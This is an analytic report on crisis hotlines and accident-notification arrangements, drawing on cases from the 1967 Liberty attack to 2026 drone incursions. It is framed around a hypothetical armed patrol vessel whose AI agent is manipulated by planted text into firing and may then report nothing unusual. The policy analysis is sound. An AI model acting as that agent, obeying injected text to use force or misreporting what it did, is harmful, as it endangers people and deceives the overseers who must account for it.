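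At 10:15 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the diplomat in charge of the Soviet embassy. Kohler told him that eight aircraft from the carrier Saratoga were going only to investigate an attack on an American ship. Half an hour later the Pentagon heard from the American attaché's office in Tel Aviv that Israel had attacked the ship by mistake and was apologising. Johnson approved a hotline message at 11:00, the operators sent it at 11:17, and Moscow received it at 11:24. In it he blamed the attack on an Israeli error, repeated that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight, and asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt.

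Davis noted that Thompson called this "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. The message certainly dealt with the right question, the pilots' orders, which Soviet observers could not learn by tracking the planes.

It was also wrong, because the pilots had permission to destroy the attackers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington had also authorised force at 10:16, just as Kohler was telling the embassy that the planes would only investigate. The flight was already over when the hotline message went out, since the fleet had ordered all the planes back 37 minutes earlier, at 10:40. The White House may not have known this, since the State Department's telegram to Moscow gave the time of the recall as 11:25.

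The error about the recall was harmless because planes are less alarming when they turn back than when they arrive. The opposite error could be disastrous. If State A told State B that its vessel was disarmed while the vessel's gun could still fire, a second shot would look like treachery.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk's account of the message differs from its text. He told senators the next day that Washington had used the hotline when an Egyptian attack seemed probable, according to a transcript in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. That matches Kohler's first telephone call, but the hotline message named Israel.

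It is hard to say how much danger the message averted. The Soviet embassy had heard the same explanation an hour earlier, and the planes never reached the scene. The hotline message added the president's personal assurance and went directly to the premier. Nothing in the American records shows that Moscow had been about to respond with force.

Israel's notice to the United States, sent through an attaché, may have mattered more that day. About two hours after the attack began, an Israeli officer told the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv that Israel had hit the ship in error. The fleet recalled its planes less than half an hour after the attaché's office reported this, and some 35 minutes before they were due over the Liberty. When Rusk protested to the Israeli ambassador, he added that the speed of the notice "may have avoided very serious consequences". Israel and the United States were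 friends, however, which made the apology easier to believe. Even so, Rusk told the senators that Israel still owed a better statement of fact, and some survivors never accepted that the attack was a mistake.

Two days later Kosygin relied on his own source over Johnson's word. Johnson had written that, according to the Israelis, the firing in Syria seemed to have stopped. Kosygin answered that this information was "not borne out", because Moscow was in constant contact with Damascus and knew of an Israeli offensive.

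### Duty officers and fixed formats

The hotline began using satellite circuits in 1978 and could send maps and charts by fax from 1986. It remained a line for heads of government, who rarely need routine notices. For those notices, the two countries agreed in September 1987 to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Of all these arrangements, the centres are the closest to a notification channel. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence.

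The first protocol to the 1987 agreement requires the centres to transmit notices of ballistic missile launches, including those that the 1971 agreement already called for. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range and submarine-based missiles, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. The receiving government can check these details by using its satellites and radars to track when and where the missile rises and where it comes down. A government that has received hundreds of accurate notices has some reason to take the next one seriously.

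Each type of treaty notice has a fixed layout with standard language. The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* explains that this helps the drafter include everything the treaty requires and makes translation easier, in some cases easy enough for a computer. The department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* describes a staff who work around the clock and translate notices in six languages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that someone tests the line by human contact every two hours.

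The protocol also lets each side send other messages "as a display of good will", and Gottemoeller and Zhukov confirm that the centres sometimes carry messages unconnected with any treaty. If State A and State B were the United States and Russia, State A could use the link to report the vessel's shot without negotiating anything first. But there would be no set format for such a message, and State A would break no promise by staying silent. Under the protocol (Federation of American Scientists copy), messages are confidential unless the parties agree otherwise, which should make it easier to admit a fault.

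The centres have no role in managing a crisis. A duty officer can translate and deliver State A's notice, but officials elsewhere have to decide whether to believe it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have proved valuable, but concede that their contribution is hard to measure. Rose Gottemoeller negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, and the treaty relied on the centres for its notices, so she knows them well but is hardly neutral about them.

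### The cyber lines of 2013

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to computer networks. They worried that one side might mistake the source or purpose of a cyber incident, and a manipulated agent poses a similar problem. They agreed on separate lines for engineers, duty officers and senior officials.

The engineers' line connected the two governments' computer emergency response teams, which deal with attacks on networks. The teams were to exchange threat indicators, such as malicious code or the addresses it comes from. The governments would ask questions about a serious incident over the link between their risk reduction centres, because staff were already on duty at both ends. To manage a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would use a secure voice line.

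The threat indicators are the most promising part for State A. An engineer who receives a piece of malicious code can search for it on their own country's networks without having to trust the sender. Planted text could be the same kind of indicator, because State B's engineers could search for it in whatever their own agents read. A match would show that the text exists outside State A's report, though it would not prove why State A's vessel fired.

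In the best-known use of these lines, President Obama's administration warned Russia in October 2016 against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters lists this as a use of the 1963 hotline, whereas press reports from that November say the message went over the link between the risk reduction centres. The press version seems more likely, because the governments had designated that link for cyber incidents three years earlier. In either case, the victim sent the message to demand that Russia stop, not to report an accident. Russian leaders did not need American evidence to know what their own hackers were doing. State A would have a harder task, because the readers of its notice would not already know the truth.

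| | What triggers a message | Who sends it | Required content | Time allowed | Could the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | An emergency, as leaders judge it | Head of government | None | None set; prompt delivery on arrival | Only against its own sources |
| 1971 accidents agreement | An unexplained nuclear incident, unidentified objects on warning systems, or signs of interference with them | The government that has the incident or detects the signs | None | Immediate | Partly: sensors may show the event but not its cause |
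| 1986 convention | A radioactive release that may cross a border | The state responsible for the facility or activity | A list that includes the assumed or established cause | First notice at once, details promptly | Largely, with radiation monitors and weather data |
| 1989 agreement, on interference | Dangerous interference with command networks | Officers who suffer it, if they choose | Set phrases | None for the complaint; the culprit must stop quickly | Yes, by examining its own equipment |
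| 1987 centres, for missile launches | A planned launch | Duty officers for their government | Date, launch area and area of impact | At least 24 hours ahead | Yes, with satellites and radar |
| 2013 cyber lines | A cyber threat or incident | Engineers, duty officers or senior officials | Threat indicators, on the engineers' line | None set | Indicators yes, motives no |

### What is left in 2026

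Russia Matters listed the hotline, the 1971 and 1989 agreements and the risk reduction centres as in force in January 2020, and no withdrawal has become public since. None of these arrangements has an end date. Either side can leave the 1989 agreement on six months' written notice.

Of the arrangements still in force, the centres have the best recent evidence of use. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, described the American centre in December 2024 as still exchanging notices around the clock, on subjects from missile launches to cyber incidents. But the centres have lost much of their routine work because Russia suspended New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. That could matter in an emergency, since routine notices keep the staff in practice and let each side check whether the other tells the truth.

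The cyber arrangements fared worse. Russia Matters reports that the working group behind them stopped meeting after the Ukraine crisis of 2014. The link between the centres was still working in 2016, when it carried the warning, but it does not oblige engineers on either side to share anything.

The 1986 convention remains in force, and it is the only one of these agreements to which China is a party.

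## Why have crisis lines failed when they were needed?

The United States and China have two hotlines and a maritime agreement, but American officials have repeatedly called Beijing in a crisis without getting an answer. A warning can also fail when the other side would have wanted to hear it. In Syria in 2016, Russian officers called the right command centre but would not give their message to the man who answered. In 1995, Norway announced a research rocket launch weeks in advance, but nobody told the Russian radar crews who later saw the rocket.

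### Twenty-seven minutes at Deir ez-Zor

By 2016 an American-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State group in Syria, while Russia was flying combat missions there in support of the Syrian government. A deconfliction line connected the Russians with the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar.

On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft attacked Syrian government forces near the city of Deir ez-Zor after planners mistook their positions for Islamic State ones. For the first time, the coalition had told the Russians about a raid in advance, but the caller gave a location three kilometres from the real one, according to Air Force Times' *Confirmation bias, mistakes led coalition to mistakenly bomb Syrian troops* (2016). Brig. Gen. Richard Coe, who led the American investigation, said this might explain why the Russians didn't object. If so, the wrong notice did more harm than giving no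 notice would have, because it reassured the people best placed to stop the raid.

When the Russians realised who was under attack, they rang the centre and asked for their usual contact, who was on the other side of the base. They declined to give the warning to the colonel who had answered. According to Airwars' *Coalition admits four key allies killed at least 15 Syrian troops* (2016), they hung up, called back and then waited on hold. The official summary, U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), puts the delay at 27 minutes. Coe told reporters that 15 of the raid's 37 strikes took place in that time. The coalition stopped as soon as it understood the message.

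The investigators could confirm 15 deaths from video. Russian officials counted 62, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted more than 80. None of these figures separates the deaths before the Russian call from those after it.

The account of the delay is one-sided because it comes from the US military's investigation of itself. Military Times' *U.S. examines airstrikes said to have hit Syrian troops* (2016) reported that, a few days after the raid, an American spokesman described the first Russian call as "a little bit cryptic" and said it did not reach the right officer. The Russians may have refused to speak to the colonel, or they may have spoken and not been understood. Either way, they seem to have relied on one man they knew. Such familiarity helped the American and Soviet navies at their yearly meetings, but it delayed the message during the air raid.

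Investigators recommended that callers give urgent safety information to whoever is available. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that the command had already made this change by the time Coe presented his findings. The line was still useful, because the raid would have gone on longer without the Russian call.

The coalition had also missed a warning from one of its own analysts, who was watching the video and typed in a chat room that the forces could not possibly be Islamic State. Nobody passed this on to the officers making the decision. State A could make the same mistake if an operator noticed the patrol vessel's agent behaving oddly and told only colleagues.

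In the vessel's case, State B might well call first, as the Russians did, because its ship would be under fire. State A's duty officer would then have to accept the warning from a stranger and get the vessel's gun switched off. If the officer first had to find the admiral, the agent could keep firing in the meantime.

### A Norwegian letter and a Russian radar station

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets that scientists would launch from Andøya, an island off the Norwegian coast. The ministry named the types of rocket and gave coordinates for where each stage should fall. The scientists had to wait for the right conditions, so instead of a launch date it gave a window of almost four weeks, between five in the morning and noon. It said that one rocket, a Black Brant XII, had four stages, but didn't mention that it was much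 bigger than anything launched from Andøya before. The ministry told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way of knowing whether anyone in Moscow had read the letter.

A Black Brant rocket took off on 25 January 1995 towards a planned altitude of 1,500 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) recounts that officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia detected it. Their job was to watch for a nuclear attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to authorising an attack, according to a history by EUCOM, the US military's European Command. Russian observers soon worked out that the rocket was flying away from their country.

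Accounts also differ on where the notice stopped. According to the Nuclear Museum, a bureaucratic error probably kept it from reaching Russian officials. According to EUCOM, Russia knew of the launch but did not tell the radar technicians. A third possibility is that the letter got through, but the officers who read it expected a routine launch because Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets.

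Each version would have needed a different remedy. If the letter was lost, a required receipt would have revealed it. If it reached Moscow but went no further than an office there, Russia needed a rule about who had to pass it on. If an officer read it and filed it as routine, the ministry should have put the rocket's size in the first line. The American and Russian risk reduction centres already exchanged launch notices in fixed formats, but only for the two countries' own missiles.

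A US warning may have been lost in Beijing in a similar way in early 2001. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, was worried about Chinese fighter pilots from Hainan island who were flying dangerously close to American reconnaissance planes. He approved a message to the Chinese military, and the American defence attaché delivered it at a meeting. In The Wire China's oral history *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026), Blair says he could never find out whether it got any further. A few weeks later, a fighter from Hainan collided with one of the planes.

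### Calls that Beijing did not take

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the Chinese case closest to State A's position, because the United States had hit a rival and wanted to say it was an accident. American aircraft bombed the building on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. The two presidents had had a secure telephone line for about a year. President Clinton tried to reach President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call. Clinton's spokesman told a White House briefing that Clinton would talk when Jiang was ready.

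After the U.S. bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese and U.S. presidents spoke by phone on the night of 14 May, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). An American official complained to Congress of an "inexplicable delay", in testimony that the USC U.S.-China Institute reproduced in *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

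The explanation itself reached China much sooner. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright went to the Chinese embassy in Washington on the Saturday night, about a day after the bombing, to say it was a terrible mistake. Clinton also sent a letter, which Jiang mentioned when they finally talked. Beijing had the American account for most of that week but put off the conversation between the two presidents. But according to the testimony, Chinese state media took several days to report the apologies, while crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings.

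On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles from Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The EP-3's pilot radioed on the emergency frequency for permission to land but got no answer. The damaged plane, with 24 people aboard, landed at a Chinese base on the island 26 minutes after the collision. Chinese officials then accused the crew of landing without permission.

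Ambassador Joseph Prueher tried to call the foreign ministry in Beijing, but it was not accepting his calls. The ministry summoned him at about nine that evening, twelve hours after the collision. Pacific Forum (2022), an American research institute, puts the silence at 24 hours. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026), Jim Moriarty, then a political counsellor at the embassy, recalls that it lasted three days. These figures may refer to different periods. American diplomats did not see the crew until around midnight on 3 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), and China held the crew for eleven days.

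It is doubtful whether anyone tried the presidential line in 2001. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the line went unanswered. But Pacific Forum reports that it was not used, and Prueher describes only calls to the ministry. Prueher already had two private contacts close to Jiang, and he used them when he thought the ministry was not passing on his words correctly.

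In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather research craft. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reported that, within hours of the shootdown, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The request clearly arrived this time, because the Chinese defence ministry publicly explained its refusal a few days later.

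### What the Defense Telephone Link requires

Austin had used the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries agreed to set up in 2008 after years of American requests. To use it, one side proposes a call in writing, stating who wants to speak to whom, about what and when. The officials talk by encrypted telephone or video only after the other side replies in writing.

The link's 48-hour notice rule, which Karson and Koh and press reports cite, applies to ordinary calls. The agreed text, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, is voluntary and lets either side request a call without advance notice during a crisis. The side that gets the request should answer yes or no within 24 hours, and it may offer another officer if the one requested is unavailable. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal.

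The notice period therefore doesn't explain the failures. A minister could accept a crisis call in five minutes. But one who refuses in writing within a day has also followed the procedure, so even perfect compliance would be too slow once the patrol vessel has fired.

David Sedney, who negotiated the link with China for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered when the Americans made test calls or offered congratulations on a Chinese holiday. He said that if the subject was sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened. So the equipment worked and someone was on duty, but that person could only take a message.

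The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 is older and sets up talks rather than a crisis line. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a loose framework for discussing how to avoid incidents at sea and in the air. It has none of the detailed rules for captains that the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972. When the Pentagon suggested using it as a basis for discussing the Hainan collision, China had already held the crew for four days. The talks are also easy to cancel. China cancelled them, along with other military dialogues, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

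### Why does Beijing not answer?

American officials tend to see the silence as a way of showing displeasure. Days after the balloon incident, Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that China opened and closed channels depending on whether it was pleased with the United States. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that China treats military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. The Chinese defence ministry's own explanation supports this. Its spokesman said in 2023 that shooting down the balloon "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

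Confusion explains China's silence in the first hours after the Hainan collision better than displeasure does. At a later seminar in Beijing, Chinese participants confirmed to Blair that their side hadn't worked out what to do. He also learned there that the navy, the army, the local party leader and the governor had sent Beijing conflicting reports. Ted Gong, an American consular officer on Hainan, recalls Chinese officials telling him that they had no telephone line to Beijing and didn't know exactly what was happening there.

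The Chinese system also discourages anyone from speaking early. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the top leaders to decide. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis in 2001, says Chinese contacts have told him their system does not allow leaders to talk freely by phone in a crisis.

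Chinese scholars and officials have a more basic objection, from which Freeman and McFarland take their title. They compare a crisis line to a seatbelt for a driver who speeds, because it makes American patrols near China less risky and so encourages more of them, when China wants them to stop. An expert published by Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, attributes the disagreement to the word "safety", arguing that Americans use it for the safety of their ships, aircraft and crews, while China means the security of its sovereignty and interests. The expert also doubts that guardrails can work between militaries of unequal and changing strength. Hu Bo of Peking University likewise argues that the imbalance in power keeps China from acting as openly and freely as the United States when the two negotiate such arrangements.

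The lack of a working line has not kept American forces away, though the seatbelt argument is partly reasonable, because making accidents less dangerous does make patrols less risky. After Hainan, the United States suspended its reconnaissance flights for a couple of months and then resumed them, and Blair's command planned to have armed fighters close by. If China's silence affected the patrols at all, it may have made them more heavily armed.

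Not all Chinese experts see a problem with the lines. *China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, another article from the Tsinghua centre, says that emergency contact is easy after an unintended incident. That is hard to reconcile with Prueher's twelve-hour wait. The article's proposal to begin crisis management on the uncontested high seas is more promising, because a conversation about an accident there need not turn into a dispute over whose waters they are.

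These explanations can all be partly right, but each would lead State A to expect a different response. If State B is undecided, it may reply in hours or days, and a clear written account could help it decide. If it is showing displeasure, better evidence about the agent may make no difference at first. If it objects to the patrol itself, it would still ask why an armed vessel was there, even if State A proved that somebody had manipulated the agent.

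Beijing did take one important call. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese commanders feared that the United States might attack before its presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings between retired officers and experts, through which Washington had learned of the fear. They think Beijing welcomed this call because it believed military action might be imminent, as it had not during the balloon incident. State B may likewise want to hear from State A if it expects the vessel to fire again. One success is weak evidence, but the public record probably makes the lines look worse than they are. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified, and officials have more reason to complain in public about a refused call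 than to disclose one that went well.

### Staffing, routing, authority and practice

A crisis line needs someone at each end at all hours who speaks the other side's language, and callers must be willing to talk to whoever answers. The Russians at Deir ez-Zor apparently wanted to talk to someone they knew. An agreed code that proves which office is calling would serve the same purpose without requiring a particular officer to be near the phone.

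The message then has to get from the duty desk to the people who might act on it, which for State B means the captains near the vessel. Similarly, the radar crew at Olenegorsk needed Norway's letter more than any diplomat did. The two governments could test this by sending a harmless notice and asking for a receipt from a ship. If State B doesn't want to reveal how quickly it can reach its ships, it could run the test privately.

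Authority is harder to arrange, because State A can let its own duty officer disarm a vessel first and explain to superiors later, but it cannot give State B's duty officer permission to talk. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's proposal for a text line on which the receiving side can acknowledge a message without formally replying. An official afraid to speak for the government may still be able to press a button confirming that the text arrived. Karson and Koh would house a channel for AI incidents in civilian agencies, because military ties are more exposed to politics. That might help, but the American calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 were to a president and a foreign ministry, not to the military.

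Regular use keeps a line working, but Sedney's holiday greetings show that it can prove little about how the line would perform in a crisis. A better exercise would include an awkward message, such as a mock report that an armed vessel has fired without orders, and would measure how long each side takes to decide what to do. The United States and China could run such an exercise on the channel they agreed on in September 2026.

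Practice will not get an answer if State B's leaders have decided to stay silent. State A should still send its account immediately, over the crisis line and through both embassies, and pull the vessel back. Albright went to the Chinese embassy without waiting for Jiang to answer the phone.

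## What happened when states had to explain weapons that went astray?

India took two days to explain the cruise missile it fired into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, although it had a hotline to the Pakistani army. It then had to persuade Pakistan that nobody had meant to attack, as State A would have to persuade its rival after its patrol vessel fired. In other cases, from the war in Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Poland in November 2022, and dozens of drones have entered NATO countries since September 2025. Governments often said that electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, had pushed the drones off course. These are the closest real precedents for the notice State A would have to send, but no public evidence suggests that a manipulated AI agent caused any of them.

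### Two days of silence over the BrahMos

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic weapon that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's air force detected it at 18:43:43 Pakistani time, when it was 104 kilometres inside India and flying south-west. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, it then turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It carried no warhead, and it damaged a wall but hurt nobody.

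Pakistani officers had three minutes between detecting the missile and seeing it cross the border, so an Indian phone call could hardly have reached them in time. A call later that evening could still have told them that no more missiles were coming. Pakistan says India did not use the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. *A broken arrow raises serious questions*, a column in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, noted that India had neither disputed nor explained this. The two directors had used the line in February 2021 to renew a ceasefire. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) notes that they had also agreed to use it for any "unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Pakistan did not call India either, and the Stimson Center faults both sides.

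India arguably had a written duty to report. The *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* (1991) requires each side to investigate an accidental violation promptly and inform the other air force's headquarters of the results without delay. Under the agreement, the two sides are also to raise urgent matters of flight safety over the telephone line between their army headquarters. The drafters had aircraft in mind, so India could argue that the agreement does not cover missiles. But Pakistan complained that the missile had endangered airliners on both sides of the border, which seems to be a matter of flight safety. A 2005 agreement on missile tests was less useful because it covers only ballistic missiles and requires 72 hours' notice, which is impossible for an accidental launch.

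Pakistan made the incident public first. On 10 March its military spokesman, Maj. Gen. Babar Iftikhar, described the object as "most probably a missile" but "certainly unarmed", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He did not accuse India of an attack and left it to Delhi to explain. The next day India's defence ministry issued a statement that blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and announced a high-level inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The statement, which was 75 words long by the Indian news site The Wire's count, did not name the missile, the launch site or the branch of the armed forces that had fired it. The defence minister still withheld all three when he spoke in parliament on 15 March.

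India surely knew which missile it had lost, so its short first statement was harder to justify than one from a government that knew little. On 12 March Pakistan summoned the senior Indian diplomat in Islamabad and told him that "simplistic explanations" were not enough. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022) also records Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation, on the grounds that the missile had landed in Pakistan. The ministry published seven questions, which Dawn printed in full. It asked, among other things, why the missile had turned towards Pakistan, why it had not destroyed itself, and whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance. It also asked why India had waited until Pakistan went public, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile.

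Pakistan had itself tracked the flight, and most of its questions were about safeguards and the chain of command, for which it had no independent evidence. State B would probably ask similar questions about the patrol vessel.

### How the Indian explanation changed

On 23 August 2022, five and a half months after the launch, the Indian air force dismissed three officers. Its inquiry had found that they caused the misfire by departing from standard procedures, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The air force's statement did not mention a technical malfunction as the cause. Pakistan rejected the finding the next day. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India was hiding systemic faults behind "the veneer of individual human error" and had never responded to Pakistan's call for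 a joint inquiry.

More details came out because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), the air force told the judges that the crew knew the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma answered that the procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect them, and that his commanding officer had changed the mission without telling him. He also described a demonstration for a visiting air commodore, which fits the Deccan Herald column's account of a misfire during an inspection exercise better than it fits routine maintenance.

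India's first account was at best incomplete. It may have been honest, because the inquiry had hardly begun, but the ministry stated the cause as a fact. It could have called the cause an assumption, as the 1986 nuclear accident convention allows governments to do. If an account later changes, a rival that already suspects a lie will treat the change as proof.

India refused a joint inquiry, which might have convinced Pakistan but would also have shown Pakistani officers how India stores, connects and launches one of its best missiles. The same objection would apply to letting State B's engineers examine the vessel's software.

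### Why did Pakistan hold back?

Press reports after the incident said Pakistan had considered a retaliatory strike but decided against it because it judged the launch to be an accident. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell infers from the precision of the Pakistani briefing that Pakistan was watching the launch site closely. If so, it might have been able to see whether anyone had fitted a warhead, though this is a guess. Even without such surveillance, one missile that hits nothing of military value doesn't look much like the start of a war.

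The timing was also fortunate. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, notes that relations were fairly calm. The ceasefire of 2021 was holding, and the Stimson Center adds that Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. Three years earlier, the two countries had come close to a wider conflict after India bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan. According to the Deccan Herald column, Pakistan would probably not have been so patient at a time like that. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that a lawyer for the Indian government later told the Delhi High Court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war". The lawyer had a reason to stress the danger because he or she was defending the dismissals, but the statement was still much graver in tone than the first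 press release.

None of this led to a new agreement. By March 2024 the two countries had not extended their system of notifying each other about missile tests to cover cruise missiles. The Stimson Center argues that India preferred to correct its own procedures because agreeing to a joint measure would have meant conceding that Pakistan's criticism was right. India also presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, and an agreement modelled on the one for ballistic missiles would have blurred that distinction. Evidently, a near miss isn't enough to get states to set up a notification channel if one side would lose face by asking for it.

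### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, Russia fired one of the largest barrages of the war at Ukraine. At about 3:40 p.m., an explosion killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The question was whose missile had caused it. Poland is a member of NATO, so a deliberate Russian attack might have drawn the whole alliance into the war.

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine said that evening that Russian missiles had hit Poland. Russia's defence ministry denied striking anything near the border. Poland's foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador but described the missile only as "Russian-made", which left open who had fired it, because Ukraine's air defences also used Soviet-designed missiles.

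A NATO surveillance aircraft flying over Poland had tracked the missile. Within hours President Joe Biden said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day President Andrzej Duda of Poland and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably gone astray while Ukraine was defending itself. Zelensky, relying on reports from his air force, replied that he had no doubt the missile was not Ukrainian. A day later he accepted that nobody yet knew for certain what had happened. In September 2023 the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that experts working for the prosecutors had identified the missile as Ukrainian.

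Zelensky may well have believed what he said, since a commander in the middle of a barrage cannot easily account for every interceptor. State A's leaders could make the same mistake if their vessel's AI agent reported nothing unusual and they therefore denied that the vessel had fired. They would do better to say that they were checking.

Poland was one of Ukraine's closest supporters, yet it believed the tracking data over Zelensky's denial. The friendship had more influence on how Poland and NATO responded. Stoltenberg said that Ukraine was not to blame and that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility, and Poland kept arming Ukraine. Ukraine had no reason to attack a Polish farm, so its intent was not in question. In the patrol vessel case, everyone would know whose weapon had fired, but State B could think of several reasons why State A might have intended the attack.

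### A warning from Belarus

On the night of 9 September 2025, more than 30 Russian drones flew into Poland over about seven hours. Many had crossed Belarus, a Russian ally, which warned Poland and Lithuania during the night. Pavel Muraveiko, the chief of Belarus's general staff, said jamming had sent the drones out of control. His Polish counterpart, Wiesław Kukuła, said afterwards that the warning had been helpful. NATO aircraft shot down up to four of the drones, the first time a NATO country had engaged Russian drones in its own airspace during the war in Ukraine.

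The warning did not persuade Poland that the drones had come by accident. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened, and told the UN Security Council on 12 September that it knew this was not a mistake. Belarus told the council that the drones had strayed towards Poland because Ukrainian countermeasures had deflected them. That was hard to reconcile with the account of Russia's representative, who said that the drones Russia had used that night had a range of no more than 700 kilometres and could not have reached Poland. He also offered talks with the Polish defence ministry.

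Poland had better evidence than either statement, because it had tracked the drones and could collect the wreckage. The number of drones was strong evidence against an accident, since jamming can easily send a few drones off course but is a less plausible explanation for 30. France's representative said that one had reached the Gdańsk region, more than 700 kilometres from Ukraine. Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones, which suggests that somebody had prepared them to connect to Polish mobile networks. Two analysts consulted by the BBC thought the incursion was almost certainly deliberate because of its scale.

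The drones carried no explosives, and prosecutors described them as decoys. Russia's representative pointed out that Poland had found no warheads. In Pakistan's case the lack of a warhead had supported the claim of an accident, but here it was weak evidence, because a government that wanted to test its neighbour's air defences without starting a war would also send unarmed drones.

Poland's own account contained an error. A UN official told the council that Poland had reported drone damage in the village of Wyryki. It later emerged that a missile from a Polish F-16 had gone astray there and torn the roof off a house. Opponents accused Prime Minister Donald Tusk of a cover-up. State B could make a similar mistake if its ship fired back at the patrol vessel and damaged something else. State A's notice would then differ from State B's public account for an innocent reason.

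### Ukrainian drones over Finland and the Baltic states

In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, and some of its drones ended up in neighbouring countries. One crashed in Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later one came down in Latvia and another hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. On 29 March two fell near Kouvola in Finland, one with a live warhead, which the Finnish authorities destroyed. By the following day Ukraine had apologised. It said it had not directed any drones towards Finland and that Russian electronic interference was the likely cause. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, had already suggested this.

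On 7 May, a drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot. Latvian officials thought it was probably Ukrainian, but at first did not rule out that Russia had captured Ukrainian drones and launched them as a provocation. Ukraine's foreign minister later blamed Russian electronic warfare. Latvia handed a protest note to Russia's senior diplomat in Riga, but much of the public criticism was aimed at Latvia's own government for failing to stop the drones. The defence minister resigned, and the affair contributed to the prime minister's resignation.

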